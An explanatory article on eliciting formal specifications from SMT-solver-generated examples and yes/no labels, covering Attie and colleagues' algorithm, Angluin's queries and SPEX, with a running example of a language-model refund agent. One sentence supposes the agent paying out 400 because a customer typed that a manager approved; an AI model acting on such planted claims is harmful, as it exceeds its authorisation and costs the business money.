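# Eliciting a behavioural specification for an AI model from solver-generated test cases and yes/no labels

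## What does it mean to elicit a specification by asking about examples?

A formal specification describes what a system should do, in a language exact enough for a machine to check any given case against it. Engineers use specifications to test programs, to monitor them while they run, and sometimes to prove that they always behave as specified. But this work often stalls because someone has to write the specification first. Eliciting a specification by asking about examples means that nobody has to write it by hand. A program generates concrete examples of the system's behaviour, a person answers yes or no to whether each is acceptable, and an algorithm assembles a formula that fits the answers. *Specification Construction Using Behaviors, Equivalences, and SMT Solvers* (Attie, Zaraket and colleagues, 2013) proposed a version of this for ordinary computer programs. *Active Learning of Temporal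 Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) does something similar for rules about the order of events, such as a service robot's pickups and deliveries.

### Behaviours and specifications

A behaviour is one input together with the output the system gave for it. For a sorting program, the list [3, 1, 2] with the result [1, 2, 3] is an acceptable behaviour, and the same list with the result [3, 3, 3] is an unacceptable one. A specification divides all behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable.

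A program's specification usually has two parts: a precondition P, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition Q, which relates the output to the input. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, explains them as a pair of promises, in which the environment promises to supply suitable inputs and the function promises a suitable output if it gets them. A behaviour satisfies the specification when P ⇒ Q ("if P, then Q") is true of it, so a behaviour whose input breaks the precondition passes whatever its output. Attie and colleagues label such behaviours "don't care", and they label behaviours good when P and Q both hold and bad when P holds but Q fails.

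Now take a customer-service agent, built on a language model, that may issue refunds. Four yes/no properties, or predicates, describe each of its behaviours:

- v: identity verified
- s: amount at most 100
- m: manager approved
- r: refund issued

The first three belong to the input and r is the output. The developer wants every refund to go to a verified customer, and wants it to be either small or approved by a manager. As a formula:

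r ⇒ v ∧ (s ∨ m)

(∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".) The developer has not written this rule down, but they will say no straight away if they are shown a refund of 400 to a verified customer with no manager involved. The formula covers only refunds, so an agent that turned every customer away would satisfy it.

### Why writing it down is hard

The standard demonstration that specifications are hard to write is sorting, a task everyone understands. Solar-Lezama goes through several attempts to specify it, using the input [3, 2, 4, 2, 1]. If the only requirement is that the output be in ascending order, [5, 5, 5, 5, 5] passes. If every element of the output must also occur in the input, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] passes. If every element of the input must occur in the output as well, [1, 2, 3, 4, 4] still passes, with one 2 too few and one 4 too many. The specification that works requires the output to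 be a rearrangement of the input, which takes a helper function to express and which Solar-Lezama admits is fairly unintuitive. Elicitation by examples relies on the fact that it is much easier to see that [5, 5, 5, 5, 5] is a wrong answer than to notice that one's own formula allows it.

A request in plain English can have more than one fair reading. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of the 2, or [1, 3, 4], dropping the 2 altogether. The person who made the request can immediately pick the right list, but nobody else can, because only that person knows what they intended.

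People can also misunderstand logical notation. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) catalogues misconceptions about linear temporal logic, a notation for statements with words like "always" and "eventually". Trained people have these misconceptions too. A tool will apply a formula as written, even if the person who wrote it misunderstood what it means.

### What the solver does

In these methods the test cases come from an SMT solver. The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories": the solver looks for values that make a formula true, given a background theory (arithmetic, say, or arrays) that fixes what symbols like + and ≤ mean. Here is a two-line formula about the refund agent:

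amount ≤ 100
r ∧ ¬v

(¬ is "not".) Both lines have to hold at once. A solver might return amount = 60, r = true, v = false. This is a satisfying assignment, and it reads directly as a test case: the agent refunded 60 to somebody whose identity it had not verified. Nobody had to think the case up. (The solver could just as well return amount = −7, since nothing in the two lines rules out negative refunds. Odd cases of this kind are normal, and a further line, amount > 0, removes them.)

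If the second line is changed to amount > 250, the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This result is stronger than a failed search because it means that no values satisfy all the constraints.

The solver may also fail to reach an answer. SMT-LIB (2026), the standard for the input language of these solvers, names the three replies "sat", "unsat" and "unknown", and allows "unknown" when the solver runs out of resources or its methods are incomplete. Some "unknown" replies are unavoidable. For arrays, a procedure exists that settles every formula without "for all" or "there exists", but no procedure can settle every formula that uses them. In Z3, the solver that Attie and colleagues use, a separate command prints the values after a "sat" reply, as Microsoft's *Basic Commands* shows.

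### Two kinds of question

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) provides the vocabulary for describing what one can usefully ask a person who knows a rule but can't state it. Angluin studied how an algorithm can identify an unknown set by questioning someone who knows it. In her poker example, the unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first hand beats the second.

A membership query is a yes/no question about whether one case belongs to a set. For example, the set might be all pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. If the first hand is 2♠ 10♥ Q♥ 2♦ 5♣ and the second is J♠ 3♥ 4♥ J♥ 2♣, the answer is no, because a pair of twos loses to a pair of jacks. For a specification, the question is whether a particular behaviour is acceptable.

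In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole rule and asks whether it is exactly right. Angluin's sample proposal is that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The answer is again no, but it must come with a counterexample, a case on which the proposal and the true rule disagree. The example with the twos and jacks is one, because the proposal counts it as a win and it is a loss. Another is 2♠ 10♥ Q♥ 3♦ 5♣ against 7♠ 3♥ 4♥ J♥ 2♣. The first hand wins with its queen, but the proposal doesn't count it as a win because it has no pair.

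A person can answer a membership query by looking at one case, but to answer an equivalence query they must compare a formula with everything they want and, if the two differ, give an example of the difference. Angluin doubted that a domain expert could be expected to do this correctly. She instead draws cases at random, has the expert classify them, and accepts the proposed rule if it agrees with every classification. A rule accepted this way is probably close to right. Roy and Huang leave out equivalence queries entirely because, they argue, non-experts cannot judge whether a formula captures exactly what they intend.

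Experiments in which people read specifications support this doubt. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people specifications for a team's movements in a capture-the-flag game and asked whether every plan that met the specification would win. Average accuracy was 45 per cent. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed a losing plan.

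Programmers reading code do somewhat better, with the same lean. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers postconditions that a language model had written for short functions. The programmers judged correct postconditions accurately 74 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 49 per cent of the time, and were about equally confident in both. It is easy to see why when one looks at the errors. In the paper's opening illustration, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The generated check skips pairs with equal values, where it should skip only the comparison of an element with itself, and so it fails on [1.0, 1.0], the closest pair there could be. (Neither experiment is quite an equivalence query, as the participants had a stated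 goal or a working function to compare with. A developer with nothing but an unwritten wish has less to go on.)

Angluin also saw a drawback of membership queries, which is that somebody has to build the case. With X-rays of possible tumours, it may be difficult to generate a complete image that has just the features the query needs. A solver can easily generate arrays and refund amounts.

### When only the person holds the specification

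The general pattern of propose, test and revise is familiar from program synthesis, where its best-known form is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). Solar-Lezama and colleagues described the main ideas in 2006, and the name dates from 2008. A synthesiser proposes a program that works on all the inputs collected so far, and a verifier looks for an input on which the program violates the specification. If it finds one, that input joins the collection, which eliminates the failed program and every other candidate that fails on the same input. The synthesiser then tries again. The loop ends when the verifier finds no such input.

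Course notes from the University of Washington give an example in which the goal is a function that returns 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. The template for the function has five blanks, each of which takes −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3⁵ = 243 candidates. The first proposal always returns 0, and the verifier returns the counterexample x = 5, where the output should be 1. The second proposal returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, and fails at x = −3. The verifier finds no counterexample to the third.

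The verifier could check a candidate by computation because the programmer had supplied a correct sign function to compare it with. In elicitation, the specification is what we are trying to find, and the only complete copy is in somebody's head. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2017) treats both situations as a learner querying an oracle, which may be a solver or a human user. The difference is small in the theory, but in practice it changes what the solver can do. The solver cannot search for a case where the refund formula differs from what the developer wants, because it has no access to what the developer wants. But it can find a case where two formulas disagree, and a person can then decide which formula is right about that case.

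### Three meanings of "counterexample"

The literature uses the word loosely, and in elicitation three different things can go by that name.

Suppose the algorithm has arrived at r ⇒ v, which requires only that the customer's identity be verified. The refund of 400 to a verified customer without a manager's approval satisfies this proposal, but the developer rejects the refund. This case is a counterexample in Angluin's sense because it refutes one proposal, and it can do so only with the developer's label.

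Suppose instead that two candidates remain, r ⇒ v ∧ s and r ⇒ v ∧ (s ∨ m). A solver can find a distinguishing case, a behaviour that one accepts and the other rejects, such as a refund of 400 to a verified customer with a manager's approval. The case refutes neither candidate until the developer labels it, and either label then eliminates one of them. Jha and Seshia list the query that produces such cases separately from the counterexample query, and note that it is useful where checking against the full specification is hard, as in unscrambling malware. Roy and Huang build their whole method on this query. In their robot example, one candidate requires a delivery after every pickup, and the other also forbids another pickup in between. The user, simulated in this run, rejects the sequence pickup, pickup, deliver, which only the first candidate accepts. Lahiri describes a coding tool, TiCoder,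 that looks for cases that distinguish candidate programs. When asked for the shared elements of two lists, it shows the user the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the result [2, 2], and a "no" eliminates the candidates that keep duplicates.

The remaining meaning involves a pair of behaviours and is the most troublesome. The algorithm builds its formula from a fixed, finite set of predicates, the vocabulary. Suppose somebody forgot to include m. Two refunds of 400 to verified customers, one with a manager's approval and one without, then fall in the same class, meaning that every predicate in the vocabulary has the same truth value for both (v is true, s is false and r is true). The developer correctly accepts one and rejects the other, but any formula in v, s and r must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. The pair therefore shows that the vocabulary is insufficient,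 and further questions won't help until somebody adds a predicate. Attie and colleagues call a vocabulary adequate when no class mixes acceptable and unacceptable behaviours. In their sorting example, a vocabulary that can only compare neighbouring elements is inadequate because it can't express that the output must be a rearrangement of the input.

### Two questions to keep apart

Lahiri insists on separating the question of whether the specification matches what the user wants from the question of whether the system matches the specification. The user is the only authority on the first question. Lahiri points out that the second has mature tools: tests on a finite number of inputs, checks on every run in production, and proofs that cover all inputs.

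A successful proof can hide a bad specification. *Requirements Development and Formalization for Reliable Code Generation* (2025) points out that verified code is still wrong for the user if the specification missed the intent. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a project on automatically translating program descriptions into formal specifications, human reviewers went through 300 test problems. Of the 14 specification errors in that set, nine were found only in the review, after a proof had already succeeded. In each case, the theorem established that a formal postcondition agreed with its executable version, but the postcondition was wrong.

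If elicitation stops at r ⇒ v ∧ s, the refund agent may always obey the formula and still refuse large refunds that a manager has approved. Even with the right formula, the agent may break it by paying out 400 because a customer typed that the manager had said yes. The developer's answers bear only on whether the formula is right, because they are verdicts on cases that a solver made up and that the agent may never have produced.

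## How does the solver-and-labels algorithm work, and what does its guarantee assume?

There are infinitely many arrays and an enormous number of possible refunds, so no developer can label every behaviour. Attie and colleagues instead divide the behaviours into a finite number of groups, ask the developer about one member of each group, and apply the answer to the rest of that group. This works as long as no group contains both acceptable and unacceptable behaviours, and much of the method consists of ways to ensure or check this.

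### Three layers of formulae

The groups come from formulae in the same way that classes come from the vocabulary: behaviours with the same truth values go together. The method uses three sets of formulae, each built from the one before it:

- The type theory fixes what the data are (integers, arrays and so on) and which operations apply to them. In practice it is whatever the SMT solver supports.
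- The equivalence theory records the user's opinion about which behaviours count as the same for the problem at hand. The user writes it.
- The vocabulary, as before, supplies the predicates for the finished specification.

Each layer ignores some distinctions that the previous layer makes, so the groups get coarser. Attie and colleagues illustrate this with sorting. Their equivalence theory treats two arrays as the same if they have the same length and each pair of elements has the same order in both. So [3, 1, 2] and [30, 10, 20] are the same, since both have the largest element first and the smallest second. If we take only arrays of three integers, and ask only whether such an array is in ascending order, there are few enough groups to count:

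| Layer | Formulae | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Type theory | anything the solver can express | infinitely many |
| Equivalence theory | a[i] < a[j] and a[i] = a[j], for each of the three pairs | 13 |
| Vocabulary | a[0] ≤ a[1] and a[1] ≤ a[2] | 4 |
| The developer's intention | none yet | 2 |

The six formulae of the equivalence theory have 2⁶ = 64 combinations of truth values, but 51 of these are contradictory. For instance, a[0] cannot be both less than a[1] and equal to it. The vocabulary does not distinguish [3, 1, 2] from [2, 1, 3], because both go down and then up. This is harmless because neither is in ascending order.

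Here, "fine class" means a group defined by the equivalence theory, and "class" alone still means a group defined by the vocabulary. Each class consists of one or more whole fine classes.

The method assumes that no fine class contains both acceptable and unacceptable behaviours, an assumption Attie and colleagues call Axiom-E. They argue that some such restriction is unavoidable because there are usually uncountably many ways to divide the behaviours in two but only countably many formulae. A vocabulary is adequate if it meets the same condition, so that none of its classes contains both kinds of behaviour. They do not make adequacy an axiom because a vocabulary can be as coarse as its writer likes, and they want it coarse to keep specifications short. Their rule of thumb is to include a predicate for every concept in the informal description of the problem, which for sorting means one for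 order and one for rearrangement.

### From labels to a formula

The main algorithm, ConstructFormula, starts with a formula that is false of every behaviour. It then goes through all the ways of assigning true or false to the predicates in the vocabulary, and treats each one as follows:

1. Write the assignment as a conjunction. If v and r are true and s and m are false, this is v ∧ ¬s ∧ ¬m ∧ r.
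2. Submit the conjunction to the SMT solver. If the solver replies "unsat", no behaviour fits, and the algorithm moves on to the next assignment. If the solver gives up, the whole construction ends in failure, and the developer has to change the vocabulary and try again.
3. If the solver finds values, fill in any variables it left open with arbitrary values, and show the resulting behaviour to the developer.
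4. If the developer says yes, join the conjunction to the formula with "or". If they say no, leave the formula alone.

The refund agent's four predicates give 2⁴ = 16 assignments. All of them are possible, so the developer answers 16 questions. With the refund rule in mind, they would answer like this:

| Refund issued (r) | Verified (v) | At most 100 (s) | Manager approved (m) | Classes | Answer |
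|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | either | 8 | yes |
| yes | no | either | either | 4 | no |
| yes | yes | yes | either | 2 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 1 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no | 1 | no |

Eleven classes are acceptable and five are not, so the formula is at first a string of eleven conjunctions joined by "or". It simplifies quickly. The eight conjunctions without a refund cover every combination of v, s and m, so together they amount to ¬r. Three remain:

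(r ∧ v ∧ s ∧ m) ∨ (r ∧ v ∧ s ∧ ¬m) ∨ (r ∧ v ∧ ¬s ∧ m)

All three contain r ∧ v, and what is left over is true whenever s or m is true. The whole formula is therefore ¬r ∨ (r ∧ v ∧ (s ∨ m)), which is another way of writing

r ⇒ v ∧ (s ∨ m)

This is the rule that the developer had in mind. (The tool hands the simplification to ESPRESSO and ABC, two programs that engineers use to simplify logic circuits.)

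Attie and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that the finished formula is true of exactly the acceptable behaviours if the vocabulary is adequate, the solver settles every query, and the developer labels every case correctly. An adequate vocabulary allows one label to decide a whole class of behaviours. After each pass through the loop, the formula covers exactly the acceptable classes among those processed so far. When the loop ends, no classes are left, so the formula covers all the acceptable behaviours and nothing else.

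Many specifications also need a precondition, in which case the algorithm runs twice. One run separates the inputs that the developer cares about from the "don't care" inputs, and the other builds the postcondition. A "don't care" behaviour can fall on either side of the postcondition, so the developer can choose whichever side makes the formula shorter. The labels must also be coherent. An input that is "don't care" with one output must be "don't care" with every output, and every input needs at least one output that the developer does not reject. The refund labels pass this test because not paying is always acceptable. If the developer rejected both paying and not paying for the same request, no agent could satisfy the specification.

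### The cost, and how to reduce it

A set of n predicates has 2ⁿ assignments, so ConstructFormula may call the solver 1,024 times for ten predicates and about a million times for twenty. Attie and colleagues offer three ways to reduce the work.

One is to use unsatisfiable cores. When a combination is contradictory, the solver can return a subset of its conditions that contradict each other. Suppose the refund vocabulary had a fifth predicate, for amounts over 250. No amount is both at most 100 and over 250, so once the solver has returned that pair, the algorithm can discard all eight combinations that contain it. This reduces the solver calls from 32 to 25. The developer still has 24 questions to answer, because contradictory combinations never produce a test case.

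A solver can also directly list every possible combination of truth values for a given set of predicates. Lahiri, Nieuwenhuis and Oliveras turned an SMT solver into an engine for this in 2006, and researchers are still improving such engines, as in *Disjoint Projected Enumeration for SAT and SMT without Blocking Clauses* (Spallitta, Sebastiani and Biere, 2024). These engines, too, reduce only the machine's work, not the labeller's.

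Partial assignments do save questions. The developer gives an answer and also marks which of the displayed values were the reason for it. If they accept a case and mark "no refund issued", the algorithm can accept all eight classes without a refund. Five answers with well-chosen reasons settle all 16 classes, one for each row of the table. But a careless reason does a lot of damage. Suppose the developer rejects a refund to an unverified customer and marks only "identity not verified". That also rejects the four classes in which an unverified customer received nothing. If the other answers are right, the result is

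v ∧ (¬r ∨ s ∨ m)

and every conversation with an unverified customer now violates the specification, even if no money changes hands. Attie and colleagues warned the participants in their user experiment against this shortcut.

The remaining way to reduce solver calls is to build the specification in stages. The paper's example is a search for a value e between positions left and right of an array. The first stage constructs a formula called eina, which is true if e occurs in that range, and the next stage uses eina as a single predicate in the search's postcondition. This helps because the maximum number of solver calls doubles with each added predicate. Handling nine predicates together may need 512 calls, but if five of them are first combined into one new predicate, which is then used with the other four, each stage needs at most 32.

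The method also gets "there exists" and "for all" in this way. To build eina, the tool adds an extra variable i for a position in the array, hides its value from the user while asking questions, and puts "there exists i" in front of the finished formula. To get "for all", it can construct the opposite property and negate it. For example, an array is unsorted if there is a position where the next element is smaller, so negating that property gives "sorted".

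### When the vocabulary lacks a predicate

Without m, the refund vocabulary makes eight classes, and one of them mixes approved and unapproved large refunds to verified customers. The developer sees only one refund from this class. If it lacks approval, they say no, and the algorithm produces r ⇒ v ∧ s, which forbids all large refunds. If it has approval, they say yes, and the algorithm produces r ⇒ v, which permits any large refund to a verified customer. Either way, the developer has answered all eight questions correctly, and the algorithm finishes without any sign of a problem.

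In both of these outcomes, the developer could at least see whether a manager had approved. If the test case doesn't show this, they see a refund of 400 to a verified customer and can't judge it. That is the better situation, provided they stop and treat it as a warning instead of guessing. Attie and colleagues, discussing vocabularies that their tool generates automatically, take a case the user can't judge as a sign that the vocabulary is inadequate and that the user should have the tool generate a larger one.

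It is easy to leave out a predicate, and the search example seems to lack one. The postcondition that Attie and colleagues print holds if the returned position contains e and eina is true, or if the search returns −1 and eina is false. It doesn't compare the returned position with left and right. Suppose a search looks for a 7 in the array [7, 1, 7] between positions 1 and 2, counting from 0. It should return 2, but 0 also satisfies the postcondition, because position 0 holds a 7 and the range also contains one. The two results fall in the same class, although someone searching that range presumably wants only 2.

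### Repairing the vocabulary

A companion algorithm, MakeAdequate, finds and splits mixed classes. It goes through the truth assignments to the equivalence theory, has the solver find one behaviour for each fine class, and asks the developer to label it. It then determines which vocabulary class each behaviour belongs to, without asking further questions. A class is mixed if it contains both behaviours labelled yes and behaviours labelled no. For each mixed class, the algorithm writes a correction formula by joining the descriptions of its yes-labelled fine classes with "or". Adding this formula to the vocabulary separates the acceptable behaviours in the class from the unacceptable ones.

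In the refund example, let the equivalence theory contain all four predicates and the vocabulary only v, s and r. The developer labels 16 behaviours. The class of large refunds to verified customers receives one yes and one no, and the correction formula, which we can call c, is

c = v ∧ ¬s ∧ m ∧ r

With c as an extra predicate, ConstructFormula produces r ⇒ v ∧ (s ∨ c). This is equivalent to the intended rule because, for a large refund to a verified customer, c is true exactly when m is. Theorem 2 of Attie and colleagues states that a vocabulary with all its correction formulae added is adequate.

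By this point, however, the developer has labelled one member of every fine class. If Axiom-E holds, those labels settle every behaviour, and joining the accepted fine classes with "or" gives a correct specification straight away. Attie and colleagues mention this formula but find it far too long to be practical. So if the developer checks adequacy this way, the vocabulary only makes the specification shorter. With an empty vocabulary, for example, all behaviours fall into one mixed class, and its correction formula is the entire specification, which in the refund example is the full string of eleven conjunctions.

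For arrays of five integers, comparing neighbours gives a vocabulary of four predicates and 16 classes, whereas the equivalence theory has 541 fine classes. A developer would have to answer 541 questions to find out whether 16 are enough.

Later work adds predicates only when the labels show a need for them. *Data-Driven Precondition Inference with Learned Features* (Padhi, Sharma and Millstein, 2016) introduced this approach for inferring preconditions of existing code, where earlier methods had needed a fixed set of predicates. *Precondition Inference for Peephole Optimizations in LLVM* (Menendez and Nagarakatte, 2016) adapted it to small compiler rewrites that are safe only under certain conditions. The tool can start with no predicates, so that all examples, positive and negative, fall in one mixed class. It takes a few positive and negative examples from the class, tries increasingly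 complicated predicates until one separates them, and repeats this until no class is mixed. Of the 174 rewrites in the paper's collection that had a precondition, the tool found the most permissive correct one for 133 within 1,000 seconds each.

These results depend on plentiful labels. In the compiler setting, the solver can determine whether a rewrite is safe for given constants, and can check the finished precondition against all possible constants and return a counterexample. The solver can do neither for a developer's unwritten wishes. A more basic obstacle is that ConstructFormula gets only one label per class. The developer labels one large refund to a verified customer and never sees the other one, so the labels cannot show that the class is mixed.

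### Arrays of any length

The refund predicates form a finite equivalence theory, but the theory for sorting is infinite because each additional element adds new pairs to compare. Attie and colleagues therefore look for a length β at which the labels for arrays can stand in for the labels of all longer arrays. To find a short representative for a longer array, they keep the truth values of the formulae about its first β positions and drop the rest.

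This requires, among other things, that every combination of truth values possible for a longer array is still possible after the cut. A solver can check this for β = 1, 2, 3 and so on until one works. In the search example, placing left strictly before right takes at least two positions, and leaving room for an element between them takes three. The paper reports that, for the version with room for an element between them, the solver rejected lengths 1 and 2 and accepted 3.

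The developer must also give a longer array the same label as its short representative. Attie and colleagues call this User-Consistency and assume it as an axiom, because it restricts what the user does.

The axiom is false for the paper's own sorting theory, whatever the value of β. With β = 3, the representative of [1, 2, 3, 0] is an array like [1, 2, 3], which agrees with it on the first three positions. The developer will correctly say that [1, 2, 3] is in ascending order and that [1, 2, 3, 0] is not. The same happens for any other β if the misplaced element comes just after the first β positions. The underlying idea is sound enough, since two neighbours in the wrong order are enough to show that an array is unsorted. But the representative would have to keep those two neighbours, and the first β positions may not include them.

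### Everything the guarantee depends on

Theorem 1 has three stated conditions, but the method as a whole needs several more. Theorem 2 also relies on Axiom-E and accurate labels, although neither appears in its statement.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | How someone could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The system is a single procedure that takes one input, terminates and gives one output | The formula cannot express the requirement | Look at the task |
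| The labels are coherent (some output is tolerable for every input) | No system can satisfy the specification | Compare the labels for different outputs on the same input |
| Axiom-E: no fine class is mixed | One label decides cases that deserve the opposite label | Label several cases from the same fine class |
| Adequacy: no class of the vocabulary is mixed | The same, usually for many more cases | Run MakeAdequate, if Axiom-E holds |
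| The equivalence theory and vocabulary are finite, or a suitable β exists | The algorithms do not finish | Try increasing values of β |
| User-Consistency | Labels for short arrays are wrong for longer ones | Label some longer arrays |
| The solver settles every query | There is no specification | The algorithm reports the failure |
| The developer labels every case correctly | The verdict on a whole class is wrong | Ask again, or ask somebody else |
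| The reasons that the developer marks are sufficient (only with partial assignments) | The verdicts on several classes are wrong at once | Ask about the classes that the algorithm skipped |

Solver failures are the most manageable item. They are impossible for some restricted kinds of formula, including array formulae that use "for all" and "there exists" only in limited ways, and Attie and colleagues let users confine their vocabulary to these. When a failure does happen, everyone knows about it. A mixed class or a wrong label is harder to deal with because the algorithm still produces a formula, and the formula looks just like a correct one. (For a language model, whose inputs and outputs are text, Axiom-E and adequacy are both much harder to satisfy than for arrays.)

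### Is this easier than writing the specification?

Someone has to turn informal ideas into formal ones. Attie and colleagues' method leaves part of this work to the user, who must write the equivalence theory and vocabulary. They call this the "primitive formalization step" and contend that it is considerably easier than writing a full specification from scratch.

A good argument for this is that an equivalence theory only has to be fine enough. Superfluous distinctions add questions but never make the result wrong, whereas a superfluous condition in a specification usually does. A developer can list identity, amount, approval and payment as things that might matter without working out how they combine, which is where people tend to make mistakes. The tool can even generate the predicates from a list of variables, a grammar of the operations allowed between them, and a maximum number of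 operations per predicate. With a more permissive grammar and a higher maximum, the same procedure yields an equivalence theory.

But the list of predicates already contains much of the specification. The predicate s is "amount at most 100", and the 100 comes from the rule. If the developer's real limit is 150, an unapproved refund of 120 to a verified customer is fine and one of 400 is not, yet both are in the same class. The developer could guard against this by including ten thresholds, but these divide the amounts into 11 ranges, which combine with the other three predicates to make 88 classes to label.

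Leaving something out of the equivalence theory is worse than leaving it out of the vocabulary, because MakeAdequate relies on the equivalence theory and can't detect the gap. This happens in the sorting example, if we read it as a theory of sorting programs and not only of sorted arrays. All its formulae compare elements within one array, so it treats a program that turns [2, 1] into [1, 2] the same as one that turns [2, 1] into [3, 4], since both outputs are in ascending order. The theory would also need formulae that compare input elements with output elements. The simplest of Solar-Lezama's failed sorting specifications, which required only ascending order, contains the same mistake, and moving the formal work to an earlier step did not prevent it.

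Attie and colleagues say that they have experimental evidence for their claim, but nobody in their experiment wrote a specification by hand, so it did not compare the two approaches. They also used the tool themselves to specify linked lists, memory allocation and several kinds of search tree. A master's thesis that Attie supervised, *Specification construction using equivalence relations and SMT solvers* (2015), added a graphical interface and further experiments. The tree and list examples suggest that experts can use the method for fairly intricate data structures, but it is still unknown whether they find it easier than writing the formula.

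Language models can now draft formal specifications from an English description, so writing one from scratch is no longer the obvious alternative to elicitation by test cases. Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Specifications*, tested such drafting on 189 programming tasks, with specifications in Lean, a language that a computer can check. In their best set-up, one model asked up to ten clarifying questions and another wrote the specification, which was correct for 65.6 per cent of the tasks, 6.3 percentage points more than without the questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs, the questions made the results slightly worse. A language model with access to the reference solution answered the questions in place of a developer, so a real developer might do less well. Even so, a developer can now start from a draft that has a fair chance of being right. Elicitation by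 test cases is then worth the trouble if it finds the draft's mistakes with fewer questions than building a specification from scratch would take.

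## How many questions are needed, and which should be asked?

ConstructFormula needed 16 answers for the refund rule, and a cleverer choice of test cases would not have reduced that number. Each yes/no answer splits the remaining candidate specifications into those that accept the case and those that reject it, and eliminates one of the two groups. One group always contains at least half of the candidates, and it may be the one that survives. With N candidates, k answers can therefore leave N/2ᵏ or more, so getting down to one takes at least log₂ N answers in the worst case. (Formulas that accept exactly the same behaviours count as one candidate.)

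The developer could accept or reject each of the 16 refund classes, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible specifications. Identifying the right one therefore takes log₂ 65,536 = 16 yes/no questions. The only way to ask fewer is to assume something about the rule beforehand.

### What an assumption saves

Here are some assumptions a developer might make about the refund agent, each stronger than the one above it:

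| Assumption | Candidates | Answers needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65,536 | 16 |
| Every request has at least one acceptable outcome | 6,561 | at least 13 |
| Not paying is always acceptable | 256 | at least 8 |
| Also, verification, a small amount and a manager's approval never make a refund less acceptable | 20 | at least 5 |
| Also, the rule is a plain list of properties that every refund must have | 8 | at least 3 |

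The last assumption rules out the refund rule, v ∧ (s ∨ m), which contains an "or" and so is not among the eight. The assumption above it holds for this rule, and under it four well-chosen cases are enough to determine the rule. The developer accepts a small unapproved refund and a large approved one, both to verified customers. They reject a large unapproved refund to a verified customer and a small approved refund to an unverified one. The labels for the other four kinds of refund follow from these. For instance, if an unverified customer can't have a small approved refund, they can't have a large or unapproved one either.

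Four is below the worst-case figure of five because some rules take fewer labels to identify than others. Some rules take more than five. If the developer wanted any two of the three properties to be enough, they would have to label all three kinds of refund with exactly one property and all three with exactly two, since any one of these six verdicts could be different without breaking the assumption. The logarithm is therefore only a lower limit on the worst case.

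The number of questions needed can be much higher than the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. Angluin considers an unknown set that contains exactly one binary string of length n. There are 2ⁿ candidates, so the logarithm is n. But each membership query tests only one string, and a "no" eliminates only that string. In the worst case the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 questions, or 1,023 instead of 10 for strings of length ten. Adding equivalence queries doesn't help if the learner may only propose sets with one string. A specification has the same structure if it forbids one rare combination of properties and allows everything else.

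### Cases on which candidates disagree

The version space is the set of candidates that agree with every label so far. A question is useful only if it is about a distinguishing case, one on which these candidates disagree, because otherwise the answer can't eliminate any of them.

Jha, Gulwani and colleagues used this idea for program synthesis in 2010. Their method picks any two candidate programs that give different outputs for some input, asks about that input, and repeats until only equivalent programs remain. In 2020, Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar applied the idea to temporal rules for robots, starting from one example and a description in English.

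Drachsler-Cohen, Vechev and Yahav (2016), in *Optimal Learning of Specifications from Examples*, criticise this arbitrary choice. If the rules are conjunctions, meaning lists of predicates that must all hold, two arbitrary rules may differ in many predicates, and a case that separates them may violate several at once. If the user rejects that case, we learn only that at least one of the violated predicates matters.

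The SPEX algorithm instead compares cases that differ in a single predicate. It starts with one accepted case and forms the strictest candidate rule, which requires every predicate true of that case. It then looks for a case that violates just one of these predicates. If the user accepts the new case, the predicate is not part of the rule, and if the user rejects it, the predicate is. Either answer halves the version space. Ten independent predicates allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conjunctions, and SPEX finds the right one with ten questions, which matches the lower limit.

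Often the predicates are not independent, and no case violates only the one being tested. In the paper's example, the rule accepts points whose coordinates x and y are both 1 or 2, and the user has accepted (2, 2). SPEX then tests whether the rule requires x ≤ 2. A point that violated only this condition would need x > 2, y ≤ 2 and x = y, which is impossible. The solver returns these three conditions as an unsatisfiable core, which SPEX uses to find two replacement points, (3, 2), which also violates x = y, and (3, 3), which also violates y ≤ 2. The user rejects both, so the rule either requires x ≤ 2 directly or requires both x = y and y ≤ 2, which together imply it. SPEX therefore adds x ≤ 2 to the formula.

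"Optimal" in the paper's title refers to a theorem that, for the predicates given, no algorithm limited to membership queries has a worst case that grows more slowly than SPEX's. SPEX may still ask more questions than necessary in some runs, and the theorem depends on finding the smallest possible cores, which can take a great deal of computation. For some sets of dependent predicates, every algorithm needs exponentially many questions in the worst case, because the conjunctions include a version of Angluin's single-string problem.

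The practical gain can still be large. In a test with 30 predicates true of the first example, SPEX needed 16 questions, while arbitrary distinguishing pairs took 55.2 on average and between 36 and 88 in individual runs. For "head and shoulders", a pattern that stock traders look for in price charts, SPEX needed between 12 and 18 questions, depending on the exact definition, while arbitrary pairs averaged between 44 and 61.

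### One question about many inputs

Instead of asking about single behaviours, an algorithm can ask directly about a whole set of inputs.

*Synthesis with Abstract Examples*, by Drachsler-Cohen, Shoham and Yahav, illustrates this with a law firm's spreadsheet. A manager types messages such as "Hi Diane, please come to my office at" followed by a time, and Excel's Flash Fill generates the rest. Its learned program begins each message with "H" and the second letter of the person's first name. For Diane this gives "Hi", so her row looks right. An abstract example shows what the program does for every name with at least two letters, so the manager can see at once that the greeting depends on the name.

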